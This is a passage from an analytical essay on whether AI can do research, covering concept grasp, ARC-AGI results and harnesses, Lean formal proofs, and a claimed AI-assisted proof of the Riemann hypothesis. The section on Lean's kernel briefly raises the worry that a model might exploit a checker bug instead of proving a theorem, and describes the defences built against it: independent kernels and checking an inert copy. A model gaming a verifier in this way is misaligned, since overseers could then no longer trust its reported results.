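In several of these cases, the model had the relevant information but didn't use it. If concepts are representations, then the model had a concept without using it, and researchers can look for that concept directly.

Chlapanis (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, did this for abstract concepts such as justice and theory. When models freely produced words for these concepts, their responses correlated with people's at 0.38 at most, while people's responses correlated with one another above 0.9. The models relied on word associations and said too little about emotions and inner states. When they were asked to rate the concepts on such dimensions, their ratings were much closer to people's. Chlapanis then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into more interpretable features, and found features connected to the senses and to social life.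 So the models had some of the information and could report it when asked, but didn't use it as people do when writing freely.

This is fairly weak evidence about whether a model grasps a concept. A feature can respond to a theme without affecting the model's answers. To show that it affects them, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the answers change to match. Resembling people is also the wrong standard for research, because a model and a topologist could associate quite different words with "compact" and both use the concept correctly.

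### Addition and quaddition

Even a perfect record leaves a philosophical doubt. Any finite set of examples fits more than one rule. Saul Kripke, developing an argument of Wittgenstein's, illustrated this with a deviant version of addition:

a quus b = a + b if the total is at most N, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose "quus" differs from "plus" only when the total is above N. If N is larger than any total anyone has checked, every sum so far fits both. Tanswell and Berg, in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, apply this to models, which learn from finitely many examples. A model might have learned quus, or a concept on which 2 + 2 = 4 everywhere except on the 1,389th line of a proof. They argue that however reliable a model has been, nobody can be sure it has learned the same concepts as mathematicians.

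The obvious objection is that this is just as true of people. Tanswell and Berg answer that their worry is specific to models, not a general sceptical argument. People share a biology and a culture, and long experience shows that they rarely diverge and are easily corrected when they do. Models are more like an alien intelligence and already behave in strange ways.

This answer is in some tension with their claim that the argument holds however reliable models become. Part of the specific reason is the models' record of odd behaviour, and a long record without such behaviour would count in the models' favour, as it does for people. The cultural difference is also smaller than the alien comparison suggests, because models learn from what mathematicians have written.

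Tanswell and Berg can still reply that such confidence would only be probabilistic. They compare it to the Miller–Rabin test, which checks whether a number is prime by trying randomly chosen numbers against it. A composite number passes each round with a probability of at most 1/4, so it passes 20 rounds less than once in a trillion times. Mathematicians still don't regard passing as a proof. This may be a good reason to deny that trust in a model can ever amount to mathematical justification, but it doesn't limit how many correct results a model can produce.

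The best reply comes from Talia Ringer, whom Tanswell and Berg quote. If a model writes formal proofs of theorems that people have already stated, its unreliability doesn't matter, because a proof checker examines every step. Lean, for example, has a fixed definition of addition, so it would reject a step that relied on quus. The deviant concept would lead to some failed attempts but no false theorems. This reply works only if the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and Tanswell and Berg doubt that a model can guarantee this when it does the translating. The reply also doesn't apply to most of science, which has no equivalent of a proof checker.

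### A dilemma for the sceptic

Someone who thinks AI can't do research because it doesn't grasp concepts has to say whether grasping a concept shows up in performance. If it does, then a system that does the research grasps the concepts involved. If grasping is something beyond performance, a system might do the research without it.

The first claim is too hasty if "performance" means a single result. A program could list every possible string of symbols and send each to a proof checker. Given unlimited time, it would find a proof of every provable theorem, but nobody would say it grasped anything. So a correct proof is not enough to establish grasp. This method will never work in practice, because 100 symbols form 10¹⁰⁰ strings of length 50, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Success across the whole ladder, in cases nobody prepared for and without an enormous amount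 of searching, is much better evidence of grasp. A system would have to succeed in this way to take over a researcher's entire job, but not necessarily to prove a theorem somebody else had chosen.

Another question is whether grasp should be attributed to the model alone or to the system it is part of. Suppose a model misuses a concept in a third of its attempts, and a checker catches every misuse. On the systems reply, the model and checker together could be credited with grasping the concept. A sceptic can insist that only the model counts and that it doesn't grasp the concept, but must then accept that the work was done without a model that grasps it.

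Searle's argument doesn't count against the other half of the dilemma. He argued against the claim that computers understand, but didn't dispute the weaker claim that they can usefully simulate people who do. A correct proof from the Chinese Room would still be a proof. The exception is work where the researcher's own understanding is part of the product. Tanswell and Berg think that proofs exist partly to give mathematicians understanding, and that handing proofs over to models undermines this purpose. That would be true if nobody studied the proofs, but people can learn from a proof even if its author understood nothing.

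The sceptic's better response is that grasp matters because it predicts future performance. A department that hires a mathematician relies on that person's judgement in situations no exam covered. If models can have potemkin understanding, their exam results don't justify the same trust, and their users have to check more of the work. Checking a formal proof takes little effort. In a field where bad judgements take years to discover, checking could take more work than the system saves.

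## How well AI systems learn new concepts from few examples

Premise 2 of the sceptical argument is that AI systems learn novel concepts poorly from few examples, where "novel" means new to the system. The evidence on this changed greatly during 2026. The top score on the best-known test rose from about 0.5% in March to 99.9% in September, though people disagree about how much of the rise is due to the models themselves.

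### Two ways of counting examples

Comparing data efficiency requires choosing a level of skill first. If one student gets 95% of new cases right after 10 examples and another needs 1,000 to do as well, the first is 100 times as data-efficient at that level.

How many examples a language model needs to learn a concept depends on whether its training counts. Training takes trillions of words, so models are extremely inefficient compared with people if it is included. But a trained model can learn a made-up symbol like ⊕ from two examples, about as well as a person would. This quick learning depends on the earlier training, just as a mathematician's ability to absorb a new definition in a minute depends on twenty years of mathematics, although the mathematician needed far less text.

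Someone who uses a trained model for research doesn't have to supply the trillions of words it was trained on again. Whether the model can substitute for a researcher therefore depends more on how many examples of a new concept it needs at the time of use than on how much text it was trained on, unless every new concept requires another round of training.

François Chollet thinks the earlier training should count too. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its starting knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation required. On this view, skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by giving a system more practice. If two programs played a new board game equally well, one after 20 practice games and the other after 20 million, Chollet would call the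 first more intelligent.

This doesn't settle whether AI can do research, since the program with 20 million games of practice still plays well. Needing so much practice would matter if the resulting skill failed on unfamiliar tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the newest of Chollet's tests, argued that reasoning models can automate a domain only if they already know a lot about it and can get exact feedback there, while human reasoning has no such limit. This argument overstates the difference, because people also reason much better about things they know. But it leads to a testable prediction that models will do badly on tasks that are easy for people and unlike anything the models have practised.

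### Grid puzzles

Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test to check this. (It has nothing to do with the school science test called ARC.) Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is an invented puzzle of this type, much easier than the real ones, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

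```
Example 1           Example 2           Test
0000    0000        0070    0000        4002
0300 →  0000        0000 →  0000        0000 →  ?
0000    0300        0000    0070        0005
5555    5555        5555    5555        5555
```

After the first example, the coloured cell might have moved down one row, or jumped to the row above the floor, or fallen until something stopped it. The second example rules out "moved down one row", because the 7 moves two. The other two rules give different answers on the test, where a block already occupies part of the row above the floor. If things fall until something stops them, the 4 lands on the floor and the 2 lands on the block:

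```
0000
0002
4005
5555
```

Other answers also fit the examples, just as quaddition fits past sums. People choose this one because they already know that things fall and that solid objects don't pass through each other. The puzzles assume only this kind of knowledge, about objects, simple geometry, basic physics and things that pursue goals. People take about 30 seconds to solve a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules in one puzzle, and people need about five minutes.

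Models at first scored no higher than 3% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), which treats anything below 5% as probably noise. The best entry in that year's public competition reached 24% on hidden puzzles (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25% on the hidden part of the test, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the same score and reports that four teams passed 85%.

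Competition entries can't use a company's largest models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard by running a model with downloadable weights on four graphics cards in twelve hours, without internet access. Several agents separately write and test programs that transform the grids. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers.

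It is less clear how much of this is learning from few examples. A developer can have a model repeatedly generate new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning. After a few million puzzles, a hidden test puzzle may not be very new to the model. *ARC-AGI-3* gives some evidence that leading models had seen the format before. When Gemini 3 received a puzzle as bare numbers, its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. The test uses those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had not mentioned the colours or the test.

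Some systems learn without the advantage of training on internet text. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch on about 1,000 puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles but not the answers. It scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger used no neural network. Their program searches for short rules that fit the examples, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at $0.000035 each. So some learning from few examples needs neither much training nor much money, but these systems are still far behind those built on language models.

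### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3, the system plays small games on a 64 × 64 grid with at most seven kinds of action. Nobody tells it the rules or the goal, so it has to discover them by playing. In one game, the player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Touching a certain marker rotates the symbol, every move uses energy, and each refuelling station works only once. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

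The score depends on how many actions the system takes compared with people who are also new to the game. *VISTA* (2026) writes the score for a completed level as

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²),

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the number a typical human tester took, roughly the median among those who finished the level. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, so a game with n levels scores

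(1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n),

with a cap so that very fast play on some levels can't make up for unfinished ones.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a human baseline of 20 actions. A system takes 20, 20, 25 and 40 actions on the first four levels and fails the fifth. Its level scores are 1, 1, 0.64, 0.25 and 0, so its game score, weighted by level number, is (1 + 2 + 1.92 + 1 + 0)/15, or about 39%. Because the ratio of human to system actions is squared, a system that takes twice as many actions as a person earns only a quarter of the credit for that level.

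This score measures data efficiency at the time of use, because each action yields one more observation. It doesn't count how long the system thinks between actions, so a model can compare hundreds of possible rules after each move without lowering its score, in effect using computation to make up for a shortage of examples.

The human figures also need careful interpretation. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the tests, announced at the launch on March 25 that humans score 100%, meaning that at least two of the ten testers who tried each game had completed it. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%. ARC Prize also made the scoring slightly easier after the launch. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that h had been the second-best tester's count, so one lucky run could set a very hard standard.

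The best AI score in the April version of *ARC-AGI-3* was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. A system that finished only the first level of a five-level game, at human speed, would score 6.7% on that game, so these models made very little progress. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% a few weeks later. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on September 3, reports two scores for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarises long histories. It took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

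The standard run cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 hidden games. At medium effort, a lower reasoning setting, the same model scored 38.6% and cost more, about $48,000, because it needed many more moves.

In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, by GPT-6.2 Astra. According to Faisal, the model got that score with an adapter and scored 70.3% in the standard harness, where Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 81.2%.

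### Why the harness matters so much

A single model's score on these games can vary widely depending on the software around it. The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on the 25 public games. The results come from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) and Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Schema* (2026).

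| Software around the model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's harness | 13.3% | OpenAI |
| With reasoning retained and long histories summarised | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding harness | 62.3% | Zeng and colleagues |
| NVIDIA's agent framework | 85.1% | *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* |
| Schema | 96.7% | Zeng and colleagues |

The first improvement came from better memory. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the plans behind them, and had to work the game out again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of dropping old text. These changes roughly tripled the score and cut the amount of text the model wrote to a sixth.

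Schema also changes how the model records what it has learned. Zeng and colleagues have the model write each game's rules as a program that predicts what the next action will do. The harness then helps the model to use the program in three ways:

- It replays everything that has happened so far and lists each step where the program's prediction was wrong. The model revises the program, ideally until the list is empty.
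- It searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. This uses up no moves in the real game.
- It carries out the plan one action at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

Without the final check, the model playing the symbol game treated refuelling stations as reusable. It continued for 42 actions after the first sign that this was false, then returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. On the ten hardest games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9% with the full harness, 52.4% without the check, and 58.8% when it described the rules in prose instead of code. So the model could often form a new rule but was worse at detecting that its rule was wrong, which fits the gap other studies have found between having information and using it.

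A similar point arose in an older dispute over the Apple study of 2025, which Bouchard cited in support of premise 2. The study found that models stopped solving the Tower of Hanoi as the number of disks grew. Alex Lawsen replied that the larger puzzles needed more text than the models could produce. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, or over 160,000 tokens at five tokens a move. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves, they could write one. The limit on length doesn't explain failures at around ten disks, where the list would have fitted. But the correct programs suggest that the models had the method and failed to carry it out reliably. The puzzle is also famous, so it is not a good test of learning something new.

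### Whether the model or the system has learned

Constantin (2026) took the sceptical view of the September result in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. The best argument for this view comes from ARC Prize's early tests, in which researchers built harnesses after seeing three of the public games. A harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the score stayed at 0%. If a harness contains its designers' knowledge of the games, a high score partly measures what the designers knew. For this reason, *ARC-AGI-3* rejected specially built harnesses for official scores, and ARC Prize gives no weight to results on the public games, including those in the table.

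That argument is weaker against the provider adapter, which contains nothing about the games and only lets the model keep its own reasoning. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly, but that wouldn't show they were slow to learn. The Decoder reports that Chollet himself accepts different settings for different companies as long as the settings and costs are clear.

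Schema is somewhere in between. It gives the model a method, which is roughly to write down a theory, test it against all the data and stop when something unexpected happens. People designed the method, and the human testers had no such help. But the method contains no rules for particular games, so the model still had to come up with every rule. The method also worked on two other sets of games. The model seems to form the concept, while the harness stores it and finds the mistakes in it.

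None of this changes the model's weights, so the learning is lost if someone deletes the notes and programs. This matters less if the notes last, and Zeng and colleagues tested whether they do in MazeBench, a world of 256 connected rooms. Their system, running GPT-6 Astra, worked out early on that the player slides across ice until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, after the harness had summarised the history at least 20 times, the system met a new ice maze, used the old rule to plan a 38-move route and predicted every step correctly.

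There are two better reasons for doubt. The first is that models with training data from after the games' release could have learned from the public games, discussion of them or thousands of imitations. Zeng and colleagues point out that in ARC Prize's basic harness, no model trained only on earlier data had scored above 30%. The hidden games are harder and deliberately different, which limits how much such training could help, but it may explain part of the rise in scores. It would explain little of the gap between harnesses, because the same model was used in each.

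The second reason is that playing efficiently doesn't show which concept the player has. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) argues that a model and a person can follow similar paths through a game without having formed the same abstractions. In this case there is some direct evidence of the model's abstractions, because ARC Prize found that Astra kept compact notes in its own shorthand, recording the state of the game and the effects of each control. A rule in such notes could work for eight levels and still fail in a ninth. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, was impressed that Astra built explicit models of this kind but thought the key question was how robust the ability is.

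### Harder and longer material

The rules of these games are new to the player, but their parts are familiar, because the designers allowed only things like objects, rotation and gravity. "A station that refuels you once" is a new concept in the way that a new type of group is new to someone who knows what a group is. These games therefore test whether a system can find a new combination of known ideas from a little evidence, not whether it could acquire a concept it has no way to define.

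The games in DiG-bench, from August 2026, use short strings of letters and symbols instead of pictures. In some of them, the player tests strings to discover a hidden rule, then has to classify new ones, losing a life for each mistake. At least one person solved every game at the first attempt, while the strongest model in the original tests won 71.4% overall and 40% on the two hardest tiers. Zeng and colleagues later tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games. At maximum effort, it won 19 with a basic harness and all 21 with Schema. At medium effort, Schema raised the number of wins from 11 to 19 and cut the lives lost from 96 to 34, mostly by testing rival explanations before answering. In other tests, which are closer to science, systems have to discover the laws of an invented world.

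Researchers more often encounter new concepts in writing, and many at once. CL-bench, which researchers at Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026, tests this with 500 long documents containing knowledge a model is unlikely to have, such as unfamiliar rule systems and procedures. Models have to use these documents to complete 1,899 tasks. The ten models in the original study completed 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, completed 23.7%.

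These scores are low partly because a task counts only if the answer meets every one of its criteria, and there are about 17 per task. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about a quarter of the tasks. The result is therefore compatible with a model that learns most of what is in the document but regularly gets some detail wrong. GPT-5.1 also dates from 2025, before the models that did well on ARC-AGI-3. The test still shows a difficulty that the games avoid. A player can learn from a wrong move immediately, but a model that misreads a clause in a long document may get no sign of its mistake.

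### How much of premise 2 survives

Premise 2 is still true of training. Nothing in the 2026 results suggests that models learn in their weights from nearly as little data as people do, and networks trained from scratch on small sets of puzzles remain well behind. This would be a serious obstacle if research in a new field required retraining the model each time.

The premise is now false as a general claim about systems in use. With a memory that works, the best systems learn the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than the median tester. This is expensive, and the systems may have practised a lot on similar games, but researchers have also practised. Bouchard's argument was reasonable in October 2025, when AI systems still failed most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, and it would have seemed even stronger in March 2026, when the leading models scored below 1% on the new games.

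A narrower version of the premise is still plausible. AI systems have succeeded with concepts that they can write down as explicit rules and test within seconds, many times over. There is much less evidence about concepts that take a whole book to explain, or that people learn by working for years with someone who already has them. ARC Prize acknowledges a similar limit in its own games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, and Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next test, due in early 2027, will require new ideas. A sceptic who relies on the narrower premise has to show that research depends on these harder concepts. That is far from obvious in mathematics, where definitions are explicit and a computer can check a proof.

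## Proof as a chain of valid steps

The forum commenter who said that a proof "is simply a->b" was largely right about what makes a proof correct. But mathematicians also want other things from proofs, and the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis has so far provided only some of them.

### A formal proof, line by line

A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. Even 2 + 2 = 4 has one. Write S for "the number after", so that 1 is S0, 2 is SS0 and 4 is SSSS0. Two axioms say how to add any numbers a and b:

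- A1: a + 0 = a
- A2: a + Sb = S(a + b)

The only rule is substitution. If an earlier line has the form x = y, a new line may repeat another line with y in place of x.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | SS0 + SS0 = S(SS0 + S0) | A2, with a = SS0 and b = S0 |
| 2 | SS0 + S0 = S(SS0 + 0) | A2, with a = SS0 and b = 0 |
| 3 | SS0 + 0 = SS0 | A1, with a = SS0 |
| 4 | SS0 + S0 = SSS0 | Substitute line 3 into line 2 |
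| 5 | SS0 + SS0 = SSSS0 | Substitute line 4 into line 1 |

A program checks line 1 by substituting SS0 for a and S0 for b in A2 and comparing the result with the line, symbol by symbol. It doesn't use the meaning of S ("the number after") or the fact that the lines are about numbers. If every S became ♣ and every + became ★, in both the axioms and the proof, the proof would be just as valid. The program understands none of this, and people can rely on it partly because it makes no judgements that could be wrong.

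Proofs of serious theorems are far longer in this form. Hales (2026) says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and had about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which AI had written in 11 days from the existing human proof.

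### Lean's kernel

Lean stores a proof as a single expression instead of a numbered list. Every expression has a type, which says what kind of thing it is. A statement is itself a type, and the things of that type are its proofs. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Here is a complete Lean proof:

```
example (P Q R : Prop) (h : P → Q) (k : Q → R) (p : P) : R :=
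  k (h p)
```

In the first line, h is a proof of "P implies Q", k is a proof of "Q implies R", and p is a proof of P. The goal is a proof of R, which the second line gives. Lean checks that line from the inside out, and the check is the same whatever P, Q and R are about. The function h takes a proof of P, so h p is a proof of Q. The function k takes a proof of Q, so applying it to h p gives a proof of R. If the second line were k p, Lean would reject it because p has the wrong type.

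The kernel is the small part of Lean that makes these comparisons. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean accepts a proof only after the kernel has checked it. Nothing else has to be reliable, including the programs that fill in routine steps and any language model that wrote the proof.

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding them, and some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has seen no model try this unasked. Still, he and others responded by building more checkers, reasoning that two independently written programs are unlikely to share a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that whatever it accepts holds in a model built from sets. Claude wrote the checker and the proof under Breitner's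 supervision. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it, so trusting con-leche on the basis of this proof still requires trusting both. A second version, con-ron, is written in another programming language to guard against bugs in the software that runs the first.

### Whether validity is enough for correctness

The commenter's remark could mean any of three things, each stronger than the one before:

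- Validity is all that makes a proof correct.
- A checked proof is all anyone needs in order to know the theorem.
- Producing checked proofs is all there is to mathematical research.

The claim about correctness is true of formal proofs by definition, but mathematicians mostly write their proofs in prose and leave gaps for readers to fill. The philosopher Jody Azzouni argued in 2004 that an ordinary proof indicates an underlying formal derivation, and that this explains why mathematicians agree so well about which proofs work. The mathematician Yehuda Rav objected that mathematicians almost never see these derivations, so the derivations can't be what convinces them.

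Rav seems right about what convinces people that an argument works, but that can differ from what makes it work. Azzouni's view is a more plausible account of the latter. When mathematicians find a step that could not be expanded into a derivation, they say the proof has a hole.

Large proofs complicate this a little. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, takes up thousands of pages. Tanswell and Berg report that even the mathematicians who worked on it believe it contains many errors, all small enough for experts to fix. Strictly, a proof with an error isn't valid, yet mathematicians accept this one. They seem to treat validity as the standard and tolerate errors they are confident they could fix. So the claim about correctness mostly holds, but it is the weakest of the three because it leaves open whether anybody should believe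 the theorem or care about it.

### When the formal statement is wrong

A kernel can confirm that an expression proves a statement. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, warns that the kernel can't determine whether the statement is the one people had in mind.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean is aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal statement is false, though Lean will still store it as a statement.

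This mistake is fairly harmless, because the kernel will reject any attempted proof of the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone wrote "n ≥ 3" as one condition and accidentally added "n < 3" as another, no number would meet both, and the theorem would be true only because it applied to nothing. The kernel would rightly accept a proof of one or two lines.

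An expert can usually spot such errors by reading the statement, but a statement depends on its definitions, which are sometimes very long. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that AI wrote. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that no group is missing from the statement's list, because otherwise the statement would be false and couldn't be proved. But if an entry on the list were defined too loosely, so that it covered more groups than it should, the statement would only become easier to prove.

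In AI-written papers, the formal proof also may not prove what the prose claims. Of 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code proved more, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily assume it did.

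Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that faithful translation from prose into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. As one example, they show that the Lean version of OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written one. This matters a great deal to anyone relying on the written argument, but less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because if the theorem is stated correctly in Lean, the Lean proof establishes it regardless of the written argument.

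### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

For complex numbers s with real part above 1, the Riemann zeta function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …,

and there is a standard way to extend it to other values of s. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. The conjecture matters because the zeros control how evenly the primes are spread. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the usual estimate, the integral of 1/ln t from 2 to a million, gives about 78,627. The hypothesis implies that the error never exceeds a constant times √x ln x, however large x gets.

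On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. The proof also covers the same question for the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

Part of the idea comes from Stepanov's method, which proves an analogous theorem about curves over finite number systems. To limit how many points a curve can have, the method constructs a function, something like a polynomial, that has a zero repeated m times at each point. If the function has at most d zeros, counting repeats, the curve has at most d/m points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Alpöge and Claude used a chain of many theta lifts to imitate a zero repeated many times. A theta lift is an operation that turns a highly symmetric function on one group into a symmetric function on another.

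Alpöge's account of who did what is the main evidence, and it gives Claude generous credit. In the passages quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says that he had the two of them combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided them to the right analogue of it, and that Claude then "far outpaced" him. He singles out Claude's suggestion that the chain have length √X for a sum over primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts when X is a million, and says there were tens of such moments. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) credits Claude with the idea of the chain itself, but in the quoted passage Alpöge says that the simpler setting "led us" to it.

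The timeline in Alpöge's note runs from October 6 to November 16 and begins with a related announcement by OpenAI, so the work did not start from scratch. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that *Quanta Magazine* described months of repeated work with Claude under expert guidance, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. The case is therefore a better example of a machine doing much of the hardest part than of one replacing a mathematician outright.

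Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no comments. Someone reading one line a second without sleeping would need 197 days to read it all. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, identifies two files that contain the whole claim. One states the new theorems, and the other proves them by citing results from the remaining 175,185 files.

Nobody had to. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) came out the next day, and it answers four questions that Buzzard had proposed for AI-written proofs eight days before the announcement:

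- Does the formal statement say the right thing? It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts in number theory had vetted it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- Does it prove that statement, and not a subtly altered one? Two independent tools compared them and found them identical.
- Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it, including con-leche and con-ron.

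The checkers worked on an inert copy so malicious code in the original could not interfere. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein reports a separate check at the University of Waterloo. The main theorems rely on nearly 1.5 million definitions and intermediate results, and the only axioms they use are Lean's three standard ones.

The problem of the formal statement hardly arises here, because people wrote the statement before the proof existed and it needs few unusual definitions. The code also can't fail to match a written proof, because Alpöge didn't publish one. He writes in his note that a prose draft was more than 250,000 pages long. A printout of the code would be about as long, at 68 lines to a page.

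### Knowing that a theorem is true

In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard on the odd result: "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Mathematicians know that the theorem holds but can't yet explain why.

Some philosophers would deny that they know even that much, at least in the way mathematicians usually know things. The argument goes back to the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977, using a computer to work through a huge number of cases. Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician had seen the whole proof, so belief in the theorem rested partly on an experiment with a machine. Tymoczko thought a real proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a person can take it in and verify it as a whole.

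Tanswell and Berg review the replies. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out that traditional proofs also depend on people calculating correctly, which is an empirical matter too. Requiring proofs to be surveyable would also rule out the classification of finite simple groups, as well as computer proofs. Someone who still distrusts the machine can repeat the check on another machine or with another program. Buzzard has described this as choosing your level of paranoia, and Lean now has a command with a "paranoid" option for doing this.

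In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof is special because anyone can, in principle, check it without trusting anybody else, which is why proofs have to be intelligible and shareable. A mathematician who believes the Riemann hypothesis because six programs accepted a proof of it is relying on testimony instead.

This difference is real, but smaller in practice than in principle. Few number theorists have checked the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and those who use it mostly trust the ones who did. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the check on Alpöge's files, whereas a reader outside the field can't check a difficult paper. De Toffoli and Duede are right that rerunning the check gives no insight, but it gives strong grounds for belief, which are enough for many purposes. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the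 Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis no longer has to be assumed, and the mathematicians who proved those results don't need to understand why it is true. As a clear example of deriving one result from another, someone has already combined the new proof with older Lean code to obtain Robin's inequality, a statement about sums of divisors.

Tanswell and Berg raise a different objection, the "reverse centaur" argument, named after a term for people reduced to serving a machine. They argue that AI proofs are harder to check than human ones, so checking can't supply a justification that the proof lacked. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, gives some reasons to accept that AI proofs are harder to check. A person who struggled with a step usually leaves traces, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, that show the reader where to slow down. AI prose tends to explain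 trivial points at length and treat new ideas too briefly, and a very polished text can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

These are good reasons to distrust a referee's report on an AI-written paper, but they don't apply to a kernel, because style has no effect on its checks. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. McBurnett reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and a step that is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself, so the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. The proof Alpöge announced was easier to verify than Masullo's, even though nobody could read it. The reverse-centaur argument still applies wherever a person has to read what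 an AI wrote, such as the 5,600 lines of definitions in the classification theorem.

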